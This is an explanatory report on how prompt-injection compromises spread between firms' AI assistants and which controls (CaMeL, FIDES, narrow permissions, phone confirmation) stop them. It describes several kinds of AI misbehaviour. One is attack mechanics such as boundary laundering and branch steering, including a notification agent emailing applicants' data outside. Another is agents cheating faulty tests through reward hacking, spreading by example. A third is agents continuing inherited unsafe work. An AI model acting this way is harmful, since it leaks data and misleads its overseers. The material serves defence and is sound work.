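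Part of the contrast comes from the definitions of local success. A content attack counts as locally successful once the message is delivered, whereas a routing attack has to send the work somewhere it should not go. Delivering a message is much easier, so it is less surprising that content attacks have a high rate of local success and a low rate of conversion.

False content can also do harm. In A2A, content attacks nearly always succeeded locally, and about 90% of those successes changed the outcome. Liu and colleagues suggest that the systems differ in how they link messages to tasks, but they did not isolate the cause. The buyer therefore can't assume that its assistant will question a false delivery date just because agents in another system questioned false claims.

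Average conversion also varied by model. GLM-5.2 had the highest, at 87.9%, followed by MiniMax-M3 at 80.2% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 76.1%. Small differences between models deserve little weight, because the model that ran the agents also judged the less clear-cut outcomes and might miss the same false claim in both the task and the scoring.

### Tracing the source and guarding the task

Liu and colleagues also tested how well a language model could identify the agent responsible for a harmful outcome. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 29.7% with only the logs that the protocols produce. The score rose to 95.5% with linked records, which connect the chosen participant, the agent that received its message, the first agent to rely on the message, and the change that followed.

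The protocols' own logs scored 69.0% for BCS, 20.0% for A2A and zero for ANP. BCS scored highest because its central service has access to the traffic. Firms that correspond directly have no such service, and the supplier and the buyer would each hold only part of the linked record. The 95.5% figure is therefore a guide to what they could achieve by pooling their records after an incident.

The researchers then added a guard that checks whether a message's identity, scope and context support how an agent is about to use it. If those checks are inconclusive, a language model reviews the message. The guard can allow the use, limit it, ask for fresh evidence or reject the message, and any limits stay with the message when it passes to another agent. For example, the guard might let the buyer's assistant read a supplier's claim about a bank account but not act on it.

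The researchers tested the guard on 195 finance pairs with one model, MiniMax-M3:

| Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Local success | 86.1% | 53.8% |
| Consequence conversion | 65.5% | 31.2% |
| Completion | about 99.8% | 95.1% |

Multiplying the first two rows suggests that the share of tasks harmed fell from about 56% to about 17%. At that rate, roughly one attack in six would still change a financial outcome.

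The guard worked differently across systems. In BCS, it stopped every routing attack before any succeeded locally. In ANP, it still let 92.9% of content attacks through, but none changed an outcome. Routing was the weak point in ANP. The guard halved local success there, but every attack that still succeeded locally did harm. Completion fell most, to 76.7%, in the BCS tasks where the attacker misrepresented its abilities. The researchers did not measure how much the guard slowed the agents or added to their cost.

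All of the tasks were synthetic, so no real bank accounts or patient records changed. The attacks also did not copy themselves into later tasks. *Agent-Canary-Mas* therefore measures how far a false message gets within one task, and its conversion rates do not show how many other assistants a compromised one would affect.

### The arithmetic of growth

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes. For assistants, a simple version is

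*R* = *m* × *a* × *s*,

where *m* is the number of messages an affected assistant sends before somebody stops it, *a* is the share of those messages that other assistants read, and *s* is the chance that such a message affects its reader and is passed on.

Suppose the buyer's assistant sends 20 messages, assistants read a quarter of them, and each of those has a 20% chance of producing another source. These inputs are illustrative, not measured. Then

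*R* = 20 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.

Each affected assistant replaces itself with one more on average. Halving any of the three factors gives *R* = 0.5. The first assistant then affects half an assistant on average, that half affects a quarter, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

The total includes the first assistant, so on average only one more is affected. The calculation is the same whether the firm shortens the time before discovery, sends fewer messages to other assistants, or installs a model that resists more often.

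Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, give the formula for the average size of an outbreak when *R* is below 1 as 1 / (1 − *R*). At *R* = 0.9 the average is ten cases, so a chain that is certain to die out can still do considerable damage first. When *R* is above 1, a chain can grow, but it can also die out if the first few cases infect nobody. In their model, a chain that starts from a single case with *R* = 2 has a 50% chance of dying out. With three separate first cases, the chance that all three chains die out falls to 12.5%.

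The value of *s* in the example happens to match the combined success rate per email in the Morris-II experiment, but the researchers had already put the hostile email in every mailbox. Estimates of *R* also depend heavily on how many contacts an assistant has. Zhang and colleagues projected values from 2.0 to 4.2 for AgentWorm by multiplying success rates of 40% to 84% by five contacts per agent. With one contact per agent, the same rates would give 0.40 to 0.84, and every chain would eventually stop.

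The formula treats all assistants alike and assumes there are always more to affect. A real chain slows as it runs out of new readers, and a business has a limited number of trading partners.

### Spread measured between private assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) also estimates *R*, using simulated office and household work. Each person has a private assistant that reads and writes documents on request. The assistants never contact one another, so a hostile instruction can travel only in the documents that people share. The larger simulations had 30 people and started with three hostile documents.

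Each assistant affected in the first 15 time steps affected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. This average, *R*, then fell below 1 as the number of unaffected assistants shrank. By the end, the instruction had reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running the two most susceptible models.

In a larger set of smaller simulations, the researchers measured exposure and susceptibility separately. Unaffected assistants adopted the hostile goal 69% to 100% of the time when they read a document carrying it, but only 18% to 55% of the documents they read carried it. What the assistants happened to read therefore limited the spread more than their resistance did, which suggests that exposure (*a*) deserves as much attention as susceptibility (*s*).

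The test setup favoured the attacker because the main attack relied on assistants contacting an outside service that the attacker controlled. A firm that restricts outside connections would block it. In a weaker version without that service, assistants that already held the instruction left it out of about a third of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. The estimates of *R* are imprecise because they come from three runs per model, and a single assistant that affected 19 others raised the highest estimate.

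How far an instruction spreads also depends on what it asks for. When the goal was to weaken a security control, leak data or falsify a record, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna runs that reached a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8%. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that harmful ideas also spread less well than benign ones among agents that persuade one another, and that a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune. They judge the risk "real but currently limited". For the buyer, a false delivery date may therefore travel further than an instruction to empty a bank account, because a model has less reason to refuse it.

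### Counting firms separately from assistants

An instruction that spreads to ten assistants inside the buyer has still affected only one firm. We can learn little about transitive trust from the number of assistants affected until one of them writes to somebody outside the firm.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with families. Barlow, Penington and Adams (2025), in *Epidemiological Dynamics in Populations Structured by Neighbourhoods and Households*, use a household reproduction number, the average number of other households that one infected household infects. The same calculation for firms is

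*R*(firms) = *g* × *H*,

where *g* is the average number of assistants at other firms that each affected assistant affects, and *H* is the number of assistants affected inside the firm.

Suppose *g* is 0.3. A small supplier with one assistant has a firm-level *R* of 0.3, so a compromise there will probably go no further. If the same instruction spreads to five assistants inside the buyer, the buyer's figure is

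0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

Barlow and colleagues cite earlier work showing that large households can amplify an infection in this way. A firm can therefore protect its trading partners by stopping spread among its own assistants, even if it does nothing to its outgoing mail. The formula assumes that every outside case is at a different firm. If the buyer's assistants all write to the same few customers, 1.5 is too high.

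Trade also runs in both directions, and a loop between two kinds of firm can keep a chain alive when neither kind could do so alone. Suppose each affected supplier's assistant affects three buyers' assistants, while each affected buyer's assistant affects half a supplier's assistant on average. The buyers look safe if we count only what they send. But one round trip from suppliers to buyers and back multiplies the number of affected suppliers by

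3 × 0.5 = 1.5,

so the chain can grow. Halving the flow in either direction brings the figure down to 0.75. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same point with assumed values for two classes of agent. In its controlled example, every route between and within the classes stays partly open, yet the overall growth factor is only 0.381. The supplier and the buyer do not need to block every hostile message, provided that together they block enough of them.

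### When many firms use the same model

A compromise spreads more easily between two firms if the same deceptive instruction works on both firms' models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers succeeded against all 13 models tested, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that worked on less robust models seldom worked on more robust ones.

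Using a different model from one's trading partners therefore helps most against crude attacks. If an instruction has deceived a robust model at the supplier, a different model at the buyer may offer little protection. These tests used single attacks, so the rates don't measure how often a self-copying instruction would survive the change of model. *Agent-Canary-Mas* and *Share-Borne AI Virus* didn't test this either, since all the agents in each run used the same model.

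A shared model also creates a risk that does not depend on a chain. Someone who finds a weakness in the model can write to a thousand firms directly, so all of them could be affected even if *R* is zero. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) distinguishes this common exposure from contagion between agents. Separating agents and varying their models can limit contagion, but only preventing or removing the common exposure lowers the shared risk.

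Different models can also make the same mistake. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that a single headline led 200 trading agents to crash a simulated stock market in 93% of runs when they all used one model, and in 92% when they used a mixture of three. Varying how often each agent made decisions reduced the crashes to zero, but they returned when there were more agents. Trading is very different from handling invoice queries, but the result suggests that the number of vendors is a poor measure of diversity, which depends on whether the models respond differently to the same message.

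### Hub suppliers

An average *R* can hide large differences between assistants. In the 30-person simulations, 53% of affected assistants affected nobody else, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the spread. The three largest spreaders directly affected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each one's documents had the most readers in its run. One document written early in a run led to 22 of the run's 30 cases, some of them 41 time steps later, and cleaning the assistant that wrote such a document does not remove the document.

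Well-connected assistants were not noticeably easier to deceive than others. Among assistants with at least five turns, about 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others were eventually affected. The well-connected ones tended to be affected earlier because the simulation gave them work earlier and more often, and once affected, they had more readers.

In commerce, a hub might be a parts distributor that writes to 500 manufacturers or a carrier that sends delivery notices to everybody. If 99 of 100 suppliers would affect nobody and one would affect 100 firms, the average is one firm per supplier. But a compromise that begins at a random supplier has a 99% chance of going nowhere and a 1% chance of reaching 100 firms. Arinaminpathy and McLean note that this kind of variation makes a chain more likely to die out than you would expect from the average. A long record of small incidents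 may therefore mean only that none of them has yet involved a hub.

An intermediary can also slow a chain. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first affected agent contact only one member of its team, the idea rarely got past that member. The researchers had developed the ideas in a team where everyone could talk to everyone, so ideas developed for the narrower layout might have spread further. A buyer that routes all outside correspondence through one assistant could get some of this protection, but if that assistant fails to stop a compromise, it becomes a hub for spreading it.

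### What human review changes

A person who reads messages before they leave the firm reduces *s*. If reviewers read a share *c* of the messages and catch a share *d* of the hostile ones they read, then *R* becomes

*R* × (1 − *c* × *d*).

If *R* starts at 2, reviewers who read 80% of the messages and catch 90% of the copies in them bring *R* down to 0.56, and the chain dies out. If they grow tired and catch only half, *R* is 1.2 and the chain can grow again. The firm would see no change in its procedures, because the reviewers would still approve the same number of messages each day. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* makes the same point about pharmacists and lawyers, whose approval of an agent's work protects people only while they actually check it.

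People in a chain can pass documents along without reviewing them. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, people forwarded every document for their own purposes and did not inspect any for instructions. The employees in the Word example did the same.

Finding and correcting affected assistants reduces *m* because each one has less time to send messages. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats this recovery as one of three processes that determine whether a failure spreads. The other two are how often failures begin and how easily other agents adopt them. A chain can grow only while new cases appear faster than people or software correct the old ones.

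The researchers also tested whether agents that rarely begin harmful work will continue it. In 20 scenarios, agents took a harmful action in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks. When they inherited unsafe work in progress, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. The researchers produced the unsafe work artificially and did not observe a chain. The result is still a reason to review handoffs between assistants, because an assistant's good record on its own tasks may not predict how it handles work it inherits.

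### Cheating that spreads by example

Bad behaviour can also spread without anyone writing a hostile instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours.

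Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Vaid did not control who had a cheating neighbour after the first round, so the gap between 44% and 2% may have other causes too. A more controlled experiment supports the main finding. Adding one accepted cheat to the work GPT-4.1 could see raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

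Something similar could happen in trade. Suppose the buyer's system closes a delivery query as soon as someone marks the parts as inspected. If the supplier's assistant sees the buyer's assistant mark parts as inspected without an inspection, it may start doing the same with parts from its own suppliers. A filter for hostile instructions wouldn't prevent this, because there are none to remove.

The study is only partly comparable with a chain of compromised firms. The agents worked on the same problem and automatically saw one another's solutions, whereas firms see little of each other's work. Copying also got the agents past a test that honest work could not pass, but most invoice queries have an honest answer, and a prompt injection can make an assistant do something that does not help with its task. The habit did not last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the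 next problem.

In one of Vaid's smaller experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it, and 34% of those agents cheated anyway. If a buyer's software rejects a supplier's message, it should also keep the message out of the files the buyer's assistants search. The choice of model could matter just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

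## Controls that stop a compromise at a firm's boundary

Suppose an intruder takes control of the supplier's assistant and uses it to email the buyer that the supplier has changed banks, giving a new ten-digit account number. The email comes from the supplier's real server, so it passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. A year later the supplier really does change banks, and its assistant sends the same email with the correct account number. The two emails differ only in those ten digits. The buyer wants to reject the first and still be able to pay the supplier after the second.

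### A form instead of a letter

The buyer could stop accepting free text for routine business and ask suppliers to fill in fixed fields, which leave no room for a hostile instruction. A form for invoice queries might take a supplier number, an invoice number, a date, and one request from a list of six.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, rank types of data by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from a list of *n* items carries at most log₂ *n* bits. For the list of six requests, that is

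log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits.

If a message from another firm can only be one of six listed items, it carries at most about 2.6 bits of information. An intruder who controls the message can pick the wrong item but can't give the model instructions for misusing its tools. Free text has no such limit and can carry those instructions.

A ten-digit account number carries about 33 bits, which is too little for a persuasive instruction but enough to identify a criminal's account. If the form has a field for new bank details, a correctly completed false request passes just as an honest one does.

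Some messages don't fit a fixed format. A supplier that needs to explain why the motors have the wrong shaft will want a comment box, and a model that reads the comments is exposed to compromise again. The buyer could send comments to an employee instead.

The buyer can benefit from the form even if suppliers do not adopt it. The buyer can use an isolated model, with no access to tools, to read each email and fill in the fields. Costa and colleagues designed their system to work this way, but left the fixed types out of their benchmark test because most of its tasks did not need them. Their test therefore did not measure the benefit of fixed formats, and the case for them depends on reasoning about what a field can hold.

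### CaMeL: a plan written before the mail arrives

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one with access to tools and one that reads outside text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, turned the idea into working software. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's instruction and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program for the whole task. It never sees outside text.
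2. When the program needs something from an email, a second model reads the email and returns the answer. This model has no tools.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the firm's rules about which values may go where.

The aim is control-flow integrity, which means an assistant can follow only the paths in a plan made from trusted information. Outside text may determine which of those paths the assistant takes, but it cannot add a new one.

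If the buyer's plan covers only invoice queries, it has no step that changes the supplier's bank details, so the false request achieves nothing. But if the buyer also wants its assistant to handle bank changes, the plan would include a step such as "if the supplier reports a new account, update the supplier file". The false email would trigger that step without any injected instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a failure of control-flow integrity.

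The buyer can close the gap with a rule at the fourth step that no account number from an outside email may enter the supplier file, but this also blocks the legitimate request.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and completed about as many tasks as before. In later tests with several agents, the drop in completed tasks was larger.

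### FIDES and the price of refusing

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lets the model decide each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as "email 1, body". The model can pass the stored text to another tool unread, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the text, but FIDES then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and refuses actions its rules reserve for trusted conversations.

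The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed misjudged cases, attacks succeeded 152 times against a plain assistant, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and zero times against FIDES with its rules on. The rules also stopped every attack when the researchers added them to the plain assistant, so storing untrusted text mainly helps the assistant complete more legitimate tasks under the same rules. The table gives the share of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack.

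| Tasks | Plain assistant, no rules | Plain assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the rules on, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than the plain assistant, and 16% more with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

The banking figures matter most to the buyer. Many of those tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, so FIDES blocked the payment or account update. Costa and colleagues describe these failures as intended. Acting on an honest supplier's email about a new bank account is the same kind of task, so FIDES would block that too.

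The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a firm has to label its data without knowing which fields an attack will use. As with RTW-A, the protection fails if a supplier's text loses its label when the assistant copies it into the buyer's records.

### Two protected agents, one unprotected request

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether agents that each run CaMeL remain safe when they work together. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers put a hostile instruction in the database. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

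The coordinator had pasted the summary into its request, and the notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted just by passing from one agent to another. They prove that any system of this kind with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source is vulnerable to it if users can ask for ordinary combinations of tasks.

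Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into an instruction and a set of data. The software rejects an instruction that depends on anything a tool returned, and each piece of data keeps the record of its origin when it moves to the next agent. The researchers tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each:

| Measure, averaged over models | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
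|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Success rates varied widely around the average: 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL, while none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than the strength of the model.

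In a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The drops were smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data. For example, a buyer's assistant might plan to look up one delivery, find that the supplier had split it into two, and be unable to add a second lookup.

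Multi-CaMeL assumes that all the agents serve a single user, but the supplier's and buyer's assistants each answer to their own firm's staff. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave agents that interact as equals to future work. The buyer's assistant can still treat everything from the supplier as data and take instructions only from the buyer's employees.

The software also has a known gap. It can miss that a value depends on an untrusted condition and label the value as trusted. The guarantee holds for the design, but this implementation does not yet meet it in every case.

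### Narrow permissions

OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the assistant, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. An attacker needs both. The assistant's job includes reading suppliers' mail, so the buyer can't remove the source, but the buyer can remove sinks that the assistant doesn't need.

If the assistant has no permission to edit the supplier file, it can't carry out a false request, but it can queue the request for the accounts department. A clerk who reads "supplier has changed banks" in the assistant's note may still think the assistant has verified this. The note should quote the email and name the sender, so that the clerk knows it is only a request. Honest requests have to wait in the same queue.

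Permissions can also be limited in scope and time. The buyer could let its assistant open only the orders of the supplier it is dealing with, and only until the query is closed. Somebody has to set these limits and update them as the work changes, and people tend to get tired of this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that almost half of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a standing rule to let some commands run without asking. Anthropic considers many of those rules equivalent to allowing any command.

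### Checks on outgoing messages

The supplier could also stop the false request before it goes out. It knows its own account number, so its mail software can hold any message in which the assistant gives a different one. Clever wording doesn't affect this check, because it compares the numbers exactly. The check would miss a number inside an image, or an email that an intruder sends without using the assistant. It would also raise a false alarm whenever the assistant had a good reason to quote somebody else's account number.

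A legitimate change passes this check as long as the supplier's finance department updates its records before the assistant writes to customers. The buyer benefits from the check but cannot tell whether the supplier uses it.

Outgoing checks can also protect confidential information. FIDES can label each text with the set of people who may read it. A text based on two others may go only to people who were allowed to read both:

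readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Suppose only the buyer and the supplier can read the price agreement, and only the buyer and the customer can read the order. If the model writes an email after reading both, the software lets it go only to the buyer's own staff, not to the customer. This keeps the supplier's prices private even if somebody has deceived the model. It also blocks a harmless note to the customer about a delivery date if the model had read the price agreement before writing it.

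Other checks, such as DonkeyRail, look for signs of an attack in the text itself. Detectors of this kind tend to become much less accurate when attackers adapt to them. They can still slow a chain of compromises. Suppose each affected assistant would affect two others, an incoming filter catches 40% of hostile messages, and an outgoing check catches 40% of the rest. Then

*R* = 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72,

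and the chain dies out. If both checks miss exactly the same messages, the second adds nothing, *R* is 1.2, and the chain can grow. A false bank request needs to succeed only once and never has to spread, so layers of imperfect filters offer less comfort to the accounts department.

### How carefully people approve

Human approval may not stop the false request, though many firms would expect it to. The best data on this come from programming. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of their coding agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

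Anthropic used the results to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a special environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. An accounts clerk who sees one bank change a week may well be more careful. But if the clerk did no better than the testers, about 86% of false requests would get through. A second, fully independent approver with the same skill would raise the share caught only to

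1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%.

Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or simply have more opinions about a plan than about a command. Either way, the buyer should ask for approval rarely and make each request worth reading. A request could show the old and new account numbers side by side, with the date of the last change and the original email.

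An automated check can take over some routine approvals, but it has weaknesses. Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people down and that Anthropic's check is better than asking them every few steps. He also notes that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent evidence. Later in August he described an attack reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time. In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but the check blocked the agent's attempt.

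Approval has a more basic limitation in the bank case because, as with a hijacked thread, even a careful clerk cannot tell from the email whether the account number is correct.

### The call to the number on file

Out-of-band confirmation lets the buyer check whether a request to change bank details is true, which controls on the email cannot do. A clerk at the buyer calls the supplier on the phone number in the buyer's records and asks whether it has changed banks. If the supplier's finance manager knows nothing about a change, the clerk rejects the request. If the supplier has changed banks, the manager confirms the new account number and the clerk enters it.

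Firms were phoning suppliers to guard against payment fraud long before AI assistants, but assistants add new ways for this defence to fail. If the buyer's assistant can edit contact details, an earlier email could have changed the phone number, so the number needs the same protection as the bank account. If the supplier's AI assistant answers its phones and looks up the answer in the same mailbox, the call isn't really a separate channel. The clerk should insist on speaking to a named employee and should record the call personally.

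The time this takes depends on how often the buyer needs to call. If it has 400 suppliers and each changes banks once every five years, it will make 80 calls a year, which take about 13 hours at ten minutes each. Calling about delivery dates would take far longer, since the same suppliers might send hundreds of changes a week. The buyer could check those changes against the carrier's tracking record and keep phone calls for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

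If the supplier has already closed its old account, the buyer should hold the payment until somebody has called the supplier to confirm the new one. An honest supplier may have to wait a day or two for its money.

| Control | False bank request | Honest bank request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Passes in the correct fields | Passes | Unusual queries need an employee |
| CaMeL or FIDES, with a rule on account numbers | Stops before the supplier file | Also stops | The assistant completes fewer honest tasks |
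| Narrow permissions | Stops in the accounts queue | Waits in the same queue | Staff time and upkeep |
| Supplier's check on outgoing mail | Stops if the assistant sent it and the number is readable text | Passes once the supplier has updated its records | False alarms about other accounts |
| Approval from the email alone | Probably passes | Passes | Attention, which fades with repetition |
| Call to the number on file | Stops unless the intruder also controls the phone | Passes after the call | Delay |

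### Salesloft Drift: a connection that had to be cut

The phone call protects one payment, but the supplier's assistant may still be writing to other customers or holding credentials for their systems. In August 2025, hundreds of companies had to cut off a business partner's software for a related reason.

Salesloft, a sales software company, sold an AI chatbot called Drift that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Drift held OAuth tokens that let it send information to the companies' customer records in Salesforce without a password. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy data from those records. *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

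According to SecurityWeek, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, from March to June 2025. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens there, so they didn't need a prompt attack to deceive the chatbot. The case is relevant because Drift's customers had given an outside firm's software standing access to their data, as the supplier and the buyer might do for each other's assistants.

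Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. By August 28, Google had found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Salesforce blocked Drift completely that day. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the attackers had also taken tokens for other services, including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

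Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published a detailed account of its losses. The attackers first entered its Salesforce records on August 12. On August 17 they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. Cloudflare heard about the problem only on August 23, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens.

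Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into their support requests. The company searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens, and replaced them all, although it saw no sign of misuse. On September 2, it notified affected customers, many of whom may never have heard of Salesloft but had relied on it through Cloudflare.

Revoking the tokens ended the attackers' access but did not recover the data they had copied. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, including those unrelated to Drift, and reconnected them one at a time with new credentials and stricter controls. A firm can do this quickly only if it knows which services it has connected.

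### What the supplier and the buyer do next

When the clerk's phone call exposes the false request, the supplier learns that something is wrong with its assistant. Neither firm can deal with the whole problem alone.

The firms should first warn each other, by phone or through named contacts agreed on in advance. An emailed warning might go to the compromised assistant, which could answer it or file it. The supplier also has to warn its other customers. The assistant keeps working in the meantime, so if it sends 20 messages a day, a delay like the three days between Salesloft's revocation and Cloudflare's notice would mean 60 more messages. An early warning will often be incomplete, as Salesloft's was, so the firms should expect to correct it.

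At the same time, the supplier revokes its assistant's credentials, and the buyer also blocks the assistant in case the revocation is slow or incomplete. If the buyer can't distinguish the assistant's mail from mail written by the supplier's staff, the buyer's employees may have to read all the supplier's mail themselves for a while.

The buyer then quarantines every stored message that the supplier's assistant has sent since the compromise began. It removes the messages from its own assistant's search index but keeps copies that only investigators can read, because deleting them would destroy evidence. Notes, summaries and task lists based on the messages need the same treatment. The supplier often won't know exactly when the compromise began, and if the buyer uses an early date, it will also remove some good messages.

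The buyer needs records that link each incoming message to every action its assistant took and every message it sent in response. It can then identify the two customers who received a false delivery date and avoid alarming the other fifty. The supplier can use the same message identifiers to work backwards to its own source. Both firms should keep the records where their assistants can't change them, since the attackers at Cloudflare tried to erase their work.

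The two firms also need to agree on when to reconnect. If the hostile instruction is still in the supplier's stored mail, the assistant could read it again after reconnecting, even with new credentials. The buyer might at first let the assistant ask only about invoices, and then restore its other permissions.

A supplier may be reluctant to raise an alarm because it could lose customers, and a false alarm would interrupt legitimate business. The contract can help by setting a deadline for reporting problems and by barring a customer from ending the relationship merely because the supplier reported one promptly.

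### Official advice and binding duties

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first from these five countries to deal specifically with agents. The joint guidance, published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organizations to consider other, possibly less risky, solutions for repetitive tasks and to ask whether some low-value processes are needed at all. The buyer could, for example, use a web form for invoice queries with no language model behind it.

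According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend that organizations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and that they use agents only for low-risk tasks. Updating a supplier's bank account would be hard to call low-risk. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the agencies as putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and complains that one of their warning examples, a procurement agent, is what many medium-sized firms were planning to introduce.

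The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had given similar advice in December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C as saying that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The centre's suggested steps follow a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards body.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft proposal for a project on how organizations should identify agents and control what they may do. The project would try out commercially available technology and produce a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses,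 and Galluzzo was still presenting the next steps in November 2026 (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Firms that already need to identify each other's agents have to choose a method before that guide exists.

None of this advice creates a legal duty by itself. A firm's binding obligations come from its contracts and from general law, such as the accounting rules behind the SEC's 2018 report on email fraud. The buyer could require its suppliers by contract to follow the joint guidance, but a phrase like "low-risk tasks" would need a definition before anyone could enforce it. The two firms would do better to list the specific actions they mean, starting with changes to bank details.
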